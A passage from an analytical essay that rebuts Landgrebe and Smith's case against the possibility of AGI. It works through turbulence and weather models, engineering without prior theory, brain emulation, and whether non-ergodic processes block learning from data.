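Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in Cologne on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Climate models have also predicted changes in an average, and their record is better than Landgrebe and Smith suggested in 2021 when they wrote that such models are "never accurate". Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, against later measurements. Ten were consistent with the measurements, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers corrected for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences.

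Averages are less useful for acting in a particular case. A doctor needs to know what is wrong with this patient, and a person in conversation has to answer this remark. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that intelligence is mostly needed for cases like these. But people face the same limits on prediction, and they usually manage without forecasting far ahead.

### Turbulence

Landgrebe and Smith's central example is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. They call it one of the simplest kinds of complex system, so if mathematics cannot model turbulence, it is unlikely to be able to model a brain.

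The equations of fluid flow have been known since the nineteenth century, when Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes derived them. For a fluid of constant density, such as water, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and outside forces. The second equation says that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out. The difficulty comes from the term (u · ∇)u, which describes how the flow carries itself along. This makes large eddies break up into smaller ones.

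In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Neither answer would decide whether B2 is true. A proof that flows stay smooth would guarantee that solutions exist without providing them, while a proof that they can break down would show that the equations fail to describe real fluids in some extreme conditions. Physicists also want a theory that explains the patterns in turbulent flow. According to an explainer on Pocket, most of these patterns were discovered by measurement, and Richard Feynman called turbulence "the most important unsolved problem of classical physics".

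Engineers have a more practical problem, because the eddies in a turbulent flow vary so widely in size. The ratio of the largest eddies to the smallest grows roughly as Re^(3/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, measures the fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. For an airliner's wing at cruising speed, Re is about 30 million. The eddies range from metres down to about a hundredth of a millimetre, and a simulation that captured them all would need more than 10¹⁶ grid points. One of the largest simulations of turbulence so far, on the Frontier supercomputer, used about 3.5 × 10¹³.

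Aircraft designers avoid this by working with averages. They split the velocity into an average and a fluctuation, then average the equations. This leaves an extra term that depends on how the fluctuations at each point vary together, and the averaged equations do not determine it. An equation for that term would bring in another unknown, and so on without end. Engineers stop the regress with formulas fitted to experiments. Symscape, a company that sells flow-simulation software, describes this approach as fairly accurate for most engineering flows, even on a laptop. Designers then test the results in wind tunnels and in flight, and make the wing strong enough for one and a half times the largest load they expect in service.

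A model of this kind is adequate by the book's own definition. A designer needs to know the lift, the drag and the loads on the structure, and errors about individual eddies don't affect those quantities. Turbulence shows that a complex system can be predictable enough to build with even when it can't be predicted exactly.

The book also says, too pessimistically, that physicists gave up the hopes raised by two papers on turbulence that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941. His theory implies that the energy in eddies of intermediate size is proportional to k^(−5/3), where k is the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller eddies. Researchers have since measured very nearly this pattern in tidal channels, wind tunnels and the atmosphere. Later work found that the theory needs corrections, especially for rare, violent fluctuations, but it still predicts a great deal about flows that nobody can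 predict in detail.

Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the brain's blood vessels are full of it, that the brain's electrical activity has some of its characteristics, and that nobody has even the beginnings of a mathematical model of either. The claim about blood is doubtful. Flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent above a Reynolds number of about 2,000. In the main arteries of a healthy brain it is usually in the hundreds, and in the capillaries it is below 0.01, so the blood there flows smoothly. The claim about electrical activity has better support, or at least there is evidence of something like turbulence in brain activity in general. Gustavo Deco and Morten Kringelbach (2020) found turbulence-like patterns in brain scans of about a thousand people. But they also reproduced the patterns with a mathematical model, a network of linked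 oscillators, so at least a partial model exists.

### Weather models that learn

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of fluid flow to calculate what happens in each box, a few minutes at a time. It adds simplified rules for clouds and other things smaller than a box. Since about 2022, researchers have built accurate models that learn from past weather instead of solving these equations.

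GraphCast, a neural network that Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead in six-hour steps, predicting each state of the atmosphere from the previous two. Lam and colleagues trained it on 39 years of weather records. It was more accurate than the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Its successor, GenCast (2024), produces many possible futures to show how uncertain the forecast is. It did better than ECMWF's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 measures.

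Forecasting centres soon began using such models daily. ECMWF began running its own, the AIFS, in February 2025, and in July added a version that produces a range of possible forecasts. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over its physics-based models on some measures. The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast. It needs 0.3% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart uses for a 16-day forecast, although the first version was worse at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones. At the start of 2026, both agencies were running learned and physics-based models side by side. In preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model's average error in predicting storms' paths five days ahead was less than half that of NOAA's main physics-based model.

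The learned models still depend on physics. Their training data come from a physics-based model that fills in the gaps between past observations, and most of them get their starting conditions in the same way. They can also forecast extremes poorly. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data and found that it could no longer forecast such storms. When they removed these storms from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast strong storms there because it had learned from storms in other regions.

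None of this directly refutes Landgrebe and Smith. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) counts a weather forecast as a partial emulation of the weather, and *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* argues that no model can ever fully capture the climate or the brain. That may well be true. But a model can leave out much of a system and still meet demanding requirements, so to support their conclusion about AGI, Landgrebe and Smith also need to explain why a partial model of the mind would not be good enough.

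In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith argued that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to work, since even a partial disturbance of the brain, as in intoxication, impairs that behaviour. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and some of these children grow up to talk, read and hold jobs. The inference is also doubtful. Damage to a brain shows what that brain depends on, but a machine that works differently may not depend on the same things, just as an electric motor runs without the spark plugs a petrol engine needs.

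### Copying a hurricane and making one

Simon distinguishes copying one person's mind from producing another system with human-level intelligence. Complexity may rule out the first without ruling out the second.

Scientists already produce realistic simulated hurricanes that don't copy any real storm. Nadia Bloemendaal and colleagues (2020) used 38 years of storm records to generate 10,000 years of artificial tropical cyclones with tracks, strengths and frequencies similar to those in the records. The simulated data help people estimate how often a dangerous storm will hit a particular coast.

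Simon compares a machine that lacks some of the brain's complexity to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine. It could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but hip-hop producers still made music with it. A sceptic who said this was not really music would have to show that the missing detail was essential. Likewise, someone who says that a machine cannot be intelligent without all of the brain's complexity has to show that intelligence depends on what is missing. This answers the claim that complexity alone makes AGI impossible, but as Simon accepts, it does not show that AGI is possible. A few numbers describe a storm well enough to generate new storms, but nobody knows how much it takes to describe intelligence.

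The book also has a shorter argument for B2. Every computer program is a combination of a few basic mathematical operations, and any such combination is a model of a logic system. So a program can approximate a complex system but never adequately model one. Simon replies that this argument confuses a model with the thing it represents. A map of the Alps is flat, but it can still represent mountains. Likewise, a program can be a logic system, as a process in a computer, and still model something that is not one.

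Simon adds that some digital systems themselves seem to have the properties of complex systems. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every square on a grid is either alive or dead. A live square survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that travel, collide and generate other patterns, and often the only way to find out what happens is to run the program. Simon also mentions neural network training. The parameters keep changing, training can get stuck in one solution when a better one exists, and a tiny change at the wrong moment can lead to a different result.

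Landgrebe and Smith reply that these programs only mimic some of the output of complex systems. They compare the programs to Penrose tilings, which never repeat although simple rules generate them. They are partly right about the Game of Life. Its squares and rules never change, and it has no supply of energy, so it has all seven properties only if we count what happens among the patterns inside the simulation. But when they explain why no program could be a complex system, they say that complex systems cannot be modelled mathematically, which is B2 itself and so can't be used to defend B2.

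A machine may not need these properties to do useful work. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) made tiny changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model from Huawei. At first, the resulting differences grew much more slowly than they should in the real atmosphere. Pangu-Weather forecasts a chaotic system well without reproducing this important part of its chaos. Good predictions therefore do not always require a model as complex as the system, though intelligence may be different.

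### The textbook and future mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith rely heavily on a textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018) by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, for their account of complex systems. They cite it to support the claim that nobody can predict complex systems reliably enough for technology. Rapaport points out that Thurner, Klimek and Hanel are more optimistic. They set out to show that complex systems are comprehensible, and they write that "complex systems are algorithmic". Computers run algorithms, so this seems to support Landgrebe and Smith's opponents.

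Landgrebe and Smith reply that the textbook uses "algorithmic" in an unusual sense. It contrasts complex systems with the "analytic" parts of physics, where scientists can write down equations and solve them. These algorithms run in nature and follow laws, but nobody can work out all the laws.

They are right that the word alone does not settle the question. In the textbook's general description, the parts of a system change according to the links between them, and the links change according to the state of the parts. This description does not guarantee that anyone can find the exact rules, but it gives no reason to think that a computer could not run them if someone did. Researchers already run approximate versions for epidemics, traffic and financial markets. After Landgrebe and Smith's reply, the obstacle is therefore that people can't discover enough about complex systems, and no longer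 that mathematics can't express what those systems do. How much people can discover is an empirical question, and the answer changes over time.

Rapaport also distinguishes "no known mathematics" from "no possible mathematics". The book concedes that mathematicians will discover new types of model, and he answers its appeal to eminent physicists by noting that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also doubts that the book's survey of existing methods is complete. For example, it says there are three types of logic a computer can handle, and he names three more. AI researchers at Buffalo, where both he and Smith worked, had studied one of these, relevance logic, for some 40 years.

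Landgrebe and Smith answer that the limit probably lies in human biology. Human mathematical ability, they say, extends only to regularities, and complex systems are irregular. This is more than an appeal to authority, but they do not prove it, and the history of probability suggests caution. A speck of dust in water jitters about unpredictably as molecules hit it from all sides. In 1905 Albert Einstein showed that its average squared displacement along a line is nevertheless proportional to the time t:

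⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt

D is a constant that depends on the size of the speck and on the temperature and viscosity of the water. The path is irregular, but how far such specks spread follows a regular pattern, and finding that pattern took new mathematics.

Some complex systems clearly have this kind of regularity. Hurricanes have typical tracks, turbulent eddies follow Kolmogorov's law closely, and human language is regular enough for language models to write fluently. These are counterexamples if Landgrebe and Smith reply that complex systems lack even this kind of regularity. So if a model only has to be good enough for its purpose, B2 is not true of complex systems in general. It could still be true of the human mind, but showing that would take evidence about minds in particular, which the seven properties do not provide.

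## Does building intelligence require a model of the human mind?

Even if B2 is true of the human mind, so that nobody can ever have a model that predicts it, AGI might still be possible, because its builders might not need such a model. Landgrebe and Smith rule this out with premises A2 (emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only route to AGI) and B1 (emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour).

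### Other routes to AGI

Landgrebe and Smith base their defense of A2 on what an AGI is for. People who fund AGI research want something useful, which means a machine that copes with human surroundings at least as well as people do. Those surroundings vary enormously. In 1949 the psychologist Roger Barker and his colleagues recorded one day in the life of Raymond, a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town, and the record fills about 450 pages. Everything Raymond did belonged to a particular setting. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a machine with human mental abilities would need parts for dealing with all such settings, which keep changing.

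A machine might do a human task in a way that people don't. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whom Rapaport quotes, said that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2021 that an unfamiliar design would not help, because any artificial agent has to deal with surroundings full of complex systems whose interactions nobody can model. A self-driving car, for example, may meet a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball.

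Simon treats this concern with coping as separate from the argument about copying the brain. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* he asks what "coping" means. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then people don't cope, since they pack both sun cream and an umbrella because they can't predict the weather, lose their savings on shares and vote for con men. If it means muddling through as people do, a machine may not need adequate models either. Landgrebe and Smith replied that Simon had criticised an argument about whether the brain is a computer, which they had not made and agreed was flawed. But his question raises an equal difficulty for their own argument about artificial agents.

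In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith added that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. That is true, but the brain does not predict it either. If the simulation received the same signals as the brain and responded in the same way, it would cope with that environment as well as the brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject artificial evolution as a route to machine intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that evolution worked without a plan, through a drive to survive that nobody knows how to engineer. They say that nobody can model evolutionary pressure outside artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They also argue that evolution is more complex than intelligence, so anyone able to emulate evolution would find it easier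 to emulate intelligence directly.

This last point is mistaken, because running a selection process can be much easier than designing what it produces. The chemist Frances Arnold showed this with enzymes. She and her colleagues changed a gene at random, tested the resulting enzymes, kept the best and repeated the process, without needing to predict which changes would help. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Arnold reported an enzyme that was 256 times as active as the original in a solvent that normally makes it far less active. Landgrebe and Smith's other points show that evolving intelligence would be hard. It took life on Earth billions of years, and nobody knows how much of that history a computer would have to repeat. Artificial evolution may therefore be hopelessly slow, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it is impossible.

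### How good an imitation has to be

Rapaport rejects A2 because it misdescribes what AI researchers are trying to do. He sees AI as the study of how much of cognition (perceiving, reasoning, using language and so on) a computer can carry out. Copying a brain is one possible method, not the goal. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. He also points out that there is no generic brain, so a perfect copy would have to be of a particular person's. People differ widely in intelligence, and as his colleague Stuart Shapiro observed, an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

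He adds that a model may work better because it is incomplete. A balloonist doesn't need to know the position of every atom of gas in her balloon, and knowing it would only distract her. Animals' senses also filter out most of what goes on around them. If people act on partial models of the world, he sees no reason why a machine could not.

In their reply to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They argue that nobody understands how even a parrot masters a new situation, so nobody knows how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness".

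Their book is hard to reconcile with this reply. It states that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks in natural environments, and that even an approximation of a complex system is "predestined to fail" because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. They want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability a mathematical proof provides. No human driver is that reliable, and Rapaport suggests asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall than people do.

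Perhaps Landgrebe and Smith use "inexact" to mean too inexact for the job, which would fit their definition of an adequate model. Rapaport's charge would then be unfair. But we would then have to find out by testing how exact an AGI has to be, which the book could not settle in advance. The phrase "at any level of exactness" is also too strong, because Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax.

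The point about exponential deviation applies to a forecast that nobody corrects. A driver keeps looking at the road. Suppose that her error in steering would double every second if she did nothing, that she removes a fraction c of it each second, and that bumps and wind add a further error d. Then the error from one second to the next is

e(n+1) = 2(1 − c) · e(n) + d

With no correction (c = 0), the error soon grows out of control. If the driver removes 80% of the error each second, it settles at d/0.6, or about 1.7 times the error that the bumps and wind add each second. She can stay on the road without being able to predict where an uncorrected car would end up.

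### Building before understanding

Landgrebe and Smith support B1 by distinguishing between describing, explaining and predicting. They argue that anyone can describe in plain English how a parrot looks for food, but that predicting what it will do requires a model of causes, which must be mathematical. In their reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, they also credit Alan Turing with the point that a machine can emulate only what someone can model mathematically.

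Whatever a computer runs is a piece of mathematics, but B1 also requires engineers to have a model that predicts the mind they want to emulate. The history of engineering gives little support to the idea that prediction has to come first. In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a governor, a pair of heavy balls that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows, they drop and open the valve again. The governor keeps the speed fairly steady without predicting when the load will change. James Clerk Maxwell did not publish his mathematical theory of governors until 1868.

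In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith allowed that engineers may have built some devices by trial and error, but held that if a device works, someone has made or can make an almost exact mathematical model of it. They thereby conceded that the model can come after the machine, and they replaced a model of the mind with a model of the machine. A trained network's program is an exact model of the network, but not of the people whose behaviour the network imitates.

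Landgrebe's own examples count against a strict reading of B1. He has pointed out that authorities certify jets without an exact model of lift, and he and Smith have written that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a vehicle by friction. They concluded that a machine needs a testing scheme, but not necessarily a mathematical one. The claim about tyres is exaggerated. Engineers often use a formula developed by Hans Pacejka and his colleagues:

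F = D · sin(C · arctan(Bx − E(Bx − arctan(Bx))))

Here F is the force between tyre and road, and x is how much the tyre is slipping. Engineers choose B, C, D and E to fit measurements of a real tyre. They call the equation the "magic formula" because nobody derived it from the physics of rubber. A trained neural network is also a formula fitted to data.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that people can build and test things without a full predictive model of how they work. (Whether tests can also show that an AGI is safe is a separate question.) They could weaken B1 to the claim that engineers need some model, perhaps a partial one fitted to data. But they accept that partial models of complex systems exist, so the weaker premise would not support the conclusion that nobody can emulate the mind.

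### What developers choose and what they discover

A bridge designer calculates how thick each beam must be from the load the bridge must carry. Developers of a neural network instead choose its structure, data and objective, let a training procedure set the parameters, and find out much of what the network can do by testing it afterwards. Landgrebe himself has compared choosing the data and structure to alchemy, because developers try one combination after another until something works.

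Developers can predict some results of training. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a language model it released in 2023, it forecast the model's average error in predicting text. It trained much smaller models, some with only a ten-thousandth of the computing, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

L is the average error, C is the amount of computing, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. The forecast was accurate, but one cannot tell from the average error whether a model can, for example, find a mistake in its own proof.

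In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an ability of this kind. Daya Guo and colleagues there had trained a model called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the program gave each one a score r. The training procedure then calculated how far each answer was above or below the average for its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

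sd(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If four of sixteen answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

At this stage Guo and colleagues gave the model no worked solutions to copy. They rewarded it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning and answer in a set format. During training, the model began to write longer answers, go back over its steps, identify errors and try other methods. Guo and colleagues described this behaviour as an unexpected result of the training. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to over 70%. Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) later found signs of the same self-checking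 in the model from which DeepSeek had started, so the training may have strengthened behaviour the model had already learned from human writing. In either case, DeepSeek's researchers did not have to model how a mathematician checks a proof.

### Artefacts that evolve

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, agree that nobody can engineer a complete emulation of the human brain, but argue that people might create something that evolves intelligence. They imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings whose engineers make simple cells that can copy themselves. Some of these cells reach Earth in frozen matter and eventually evolve into human beings. Schulz and Hastings consider this highly improbable but not impossible. By their definition, a machine has specialised parts and a purpose, and either is an artefact or "has evolved from an artefact". If their story were true, people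 would be intelligent machines.

They add that a truly intelligent system would be unpredictable almost by definition. In their view, this would not prevent anyone from creating such a system, and would only mean that it was not a machine in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

Landgrebe and Smith answered that nobody can create an artefact that evolves. They said that engineers design a machine using a fixed list of quantities, whereas an evolving system gains new ones. Biologists have come close to a counterexample. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes, and they did not know what 149 of them did. Roy Moger-Reischer and colleagues (2023) let a close relative of this bacterium evolve for 2,000 generations, and it regained the fitness it had lost when the designers removed genes. The designers had copied the genes from a natural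 bacterium and put the genome into an existing cell, so they had not made life from scratch. But they had made something that could evolve, and they did it without a full model of how it worked.

Landgrebe and Smith define a machine as a logic system that people have planned and built, so they can say that a living cell is not a machine. The word can be used that way, but their claim that no machine will evolve intelligence is then partly a matter of definition, and people might still create something intelligent that does not count as a machine. This has limited practical importance, since Schulz and Hastings accept that machines are unlikely to evolve intelligence and would take a very long time to do so. Their scenario is relevant to the claim that AGI can never exist, but it gives no reason to expect AGI soon.

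### Worms, flies and mice

If A2 were true, the best guide to progress towards AGI would be research on copying brains, which has advanced slowly. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but forty years later no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly they affect each other, and it leaves out chemical signals that travel by other routes. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and found that the others often responded differently than expected from the wiring. In 2024, Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing simulated 136 of the neurons in detail and connected them to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food.

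In October 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of the about 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to build a simulation of the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The simulation leaves out hormones, learning and most differences between types of neuron, but it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a simulation of this kind to a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, though separate control programs moved its legs.

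Researchers have mapped the detailed wiring of only a small part of the mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, containing about 84,000 neurons and 500 million connections. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human brain about 86 billion. Also in 2025, the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners simulated nearly ten million neurons of mouse cortex on a supercomputer, but they combined data from many animals rather than copying a particular mouse.

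Language models have learned to write, program and prove theorems, although nobody can yet emulate even a worm's brain. This is strong evidence that much of what human minds do can be reproduced without copying a brain. A defender of A2 now has to name an ability that general intelligence requires and only a copy of a brain could have.

Uploading, unlike AGI, aims to copy a particular person's mind to a computer. The book says that explaining how a mind arises from its body would require understanding every cell that contributes to consciousness, and doing this for individual people, not just for people in general. Rapaport rightly finds this an excessive demand on AGI. It is a much more reasonable demand on uploading, since a system with human-level intelligence but the wrong memories and character would not be the person who hoped to survive.

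Simon notes that a slightly stronger link between two neurons could tip a few decisions and change the course of a life. Artificial networks are also sensitive to small changes, but engineers can copy their parameters exactly from a file, whereas nobody can read the corresponding values from a living human brain. Even a very good upload would soon start to make different choices from the original, just as a small change in circumstances would have changed the original's own choices. An upload would therefore have to preserve what makes the person who they are, but would not have to predict everything they would do. Nobody knows how much detail this takes. Simon also leaves open whether someone could survive a change from a biological to an artificial kind of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's premises are therefore a more serious problem for people who hope to live on in a computer than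 for people trying to build an AGI.

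## Does a changing world defeat learning from data?

A network that learns from examples doesn't need a theory of the mind that produced them, but the examples have to resemble the inputs it will get later. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that past data cannot represent the conditions in which a general machine would have to work, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. They call this the formal core of their argument.

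### One history and many

In an ergodic process, one long history shows the same averages as the full range of possible histories. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for an ergodic system and almost every starting state x,

lim (n→∞) (1/n) · Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f], with k running from 0 to n − 1

T moves the system forward by one step, and f is anything an observer might measure. The left side is the average of f over a single history as that history grows longer, and E[f] is the average of f over all possible states, weighted by their probability. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an undisturbed bottle of water. Over a long enough time, a single molecule spends about half its time in the top half of the bottle, and about half of all the molecules are there at any moment.

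As an example of a non-ergodic process, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters's *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. Averaged across players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth. This is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5% of their wealth each round.

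Over many rounds the gap becomes enormous. If a large number of players start with €100 and play 100 rounds, their expected average wealth is about €13,000, while the player in the middle of the ranking has about 50 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and only about 14% get them. A few huge fortunes pull up the average. (Some economists reject Peters's wider claims about their field, as the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports, but the arithmetic is correct.)

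Although the gamble is non-ergodic, it is easy to learn. Anyone who watches one player for a few hundred rounds can work out both multipliers, estimate the odds, and predict that the player will probably end up with almost nothing. Landgrebe and Smith add that the example is simple and that its regularity does not carry over to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to learn.

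### From non-ergodicity to unrepresentative data

Training lowers a model's average error on the examples that its developers have collected, which statisticians call the empirical risk. What matters in use is the true risk,

R(f) = E_D[ℓ(f(x), y)]

This is the expected error ℓ of the prediction f(x), when the right answer is y, over cases from a distribution D. The empirical risk is a good estimate of the true risk if the training examples come from the same D and there are enough of them for the kind of model. Landgrebe and Smith call the distribution in training D₀ and the one in use D₁. They argue that with a non-ergodic process, D₁ always includes something that D₀ lacks, so a small error in training gives "no guarantee as to future performance".

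A simple coin shows that this does not follow. Suppose that someone picks a coin at random from two, one with a 0.3 chance of heads and the other with a 0.7 chance, and then flips it forever. The average over all possible histories is 50% heads, but every single history settles at 30% or 70%. The process is therefore non-ergodic. Yet a learner can soon tell which coin it has. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin are

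(7/3)^(h − t) to 1

A learner that goes by the majority of past flips will correctly identify which side the coin favors about 98% of the time after 25 flips and 99.8% of the time after 49. What it has learned then applies to every future flip of that coin.

Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) proved a general theorem to the same effect in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*. It covers any process that has finitely many outcomes and laws that stay the same over time, whether or not the process is ergodic. A learner who starts with the right beliefs and keeps updating them will eventually predict the near future almost as well as someone who knew the true long-run frequencies from the start, except in rare periods. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and it does not cover predictions about the distant future.

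In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) studied mixtures, which are processes where, as with the coin, one of several simpler processes is chosen at the start and used throughout. If a given amount of data is enough to learn each simpler process, it is also enough to learn the mixture, provided the learner only needs to predict the history it is in. They point out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used similar reasoning to argue that weather forecasters do not need a full model of the atmosphere's dynamics.

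Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine trained on one history may fail in another, since no number of flips of the 0.7 coin will reveal how the 0.3 coin behaves. But developers can collect data from many histories, and a machine can keep learning after it enters a new one.

### When change does harm

The argument runs together several things that Peters (2012), in *Time, for a change*, helps to separate. In physics, a process is ergodic if averages over time and averages over many copies agree. Economists, he notes, often use the word for a process whose laws do not change, which statisticians call stationary. Ergodicity in the physicist's sense implies fixed laws, but fixed laws do not imply ergodicity. Distribution shift is different again, because it is a mismatch between a particular set of training data and a particular use. Four coins show how these properties can come apart:

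| The coin's chance of heads | Ergodic? | Fixed laws? | What happens to a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | Yes | Yes | It learns the coin |
| 0.3 or 0.7, picked once | No | Yes | It learns its own coin and nothing about the other |
| Switches between 0.3 and 0.7 at random, about once in 10,000 flips | Yes | Yes | After each switch it makes mistakes until it notices |
| Creeps upwards with every flip | No | No | Old flips mislead it |

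Whether a process is ergodic is a poor guide to whether past data will be useful. A learner trained on 1,000 flips of the switching coin can face a severe distribution shift, even though the process is ergodic. The coin picked once is non-ergodic, but it causes no shift for a learner that is trained and tested on that same coin.

Changing laws are a more serious problem, but how serious depends on their speed. Suppose that the creeping coin's chance of heads, p, is near one half and rises by v with each flip. If a learner estimates p from the last m flips, its typical error E is roughly given by

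E² = p(1 − p)/m + (vm/2)²

The first term is the effect of luck, which shrinks as m grows. The second is the effect of out-of-date flips, which grows with m. If v is 0.0001, it is best to use about the last 370 flips, and the typical error is 3 percentage points. If the coin changes ten times as fast, it is best to use about the last 80, and the typical error is 7 points. A learner can keep up with a changing world if useful evidence arrives faster than the world changes.

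How much a change harms a learned system also depends on what changes. If people start writing emails about new subjects, a spam filter may work as well as before, as long as it learned something that is still true of spam. But if users start to treat newsletters as spam, the old labels for newsletters are wrong and the filter needs new ones.

Landgrebe and Smith's own wording therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. When the conditions of use differ from those of training, the usual guarantee no longer applies, but a machine may still succeed, and experiments can test whether it does.

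### More conversations than stars

Landgrebe and Smith first made this kind of argument about human conversation, which they described in 2019 as "erratic". In their example, Mary's seventh remark makes Jack think of something she said in the third round, which reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. His answer makes perfect sense to him but surprises her. They concluded that people's remarks vary too much for anyone to collect enough of them to train a machine, even with datasets far larger than those of the time. They later added that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, and after a few more, than stars in the universe.

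A huge number of possibilities makes learning impossible only if each has to be learned separately. If each turn of a conversation allows 1,000 sensible replies, four turns do allow a trillion conversations. But there are also about 10⁴⁰ ways to pair up two 20-digit numbers, and people learn to add them from a few hundred sums. Children also learn language from a negligible sample of what people might say, hearing perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13.

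Language is also more predictable than the 2019 paper suggests. The paper compares a remark to the decay of a radioactive atom, which does not depend on what happened before. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that each letter of English carries about one bit of information. If letters and spaces came at random, each would carry 4.75 bits. The paper also objects that standard models of random processes look only at the previous step, whereas Jack went back four rounds. But language models take into account the whole conversation so far, up to a maximum length.

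Landgrebe and Smith cited GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to show how little the models of the time could do. It had answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. In 2020 its successor, GPT-3, correctly answered 14.6% of questions from the same collection, and 29.9% when its prompt included 64 examples. GPT-3 worked in much the same way as GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger and had learned from far more text.

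Their remaining objection is that recordings leave out how the listener interprets each remark, so a machine cannot learn to interpret. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply to a different impossibility argument, usefully points out that what a machine can learn depends on what its data include. No machine could learn to predict messages in a code whose secret key is missing from the data, but adding the intermediate steps can make a problem much easier. Written language includes many such steps. Novelists describe what their characters take each other to mean, and people on internet forums argue at length about what someone meant.

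### How far new combinations can go

To handle so many possibilities, a learner needs compositional generalisation, the ability to deal with new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Neural networks used to be very bad at this. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on commands such as "walk twice", and on "jump" by itself. The networks then got only about 1% of combinations such as "jump twice" right.

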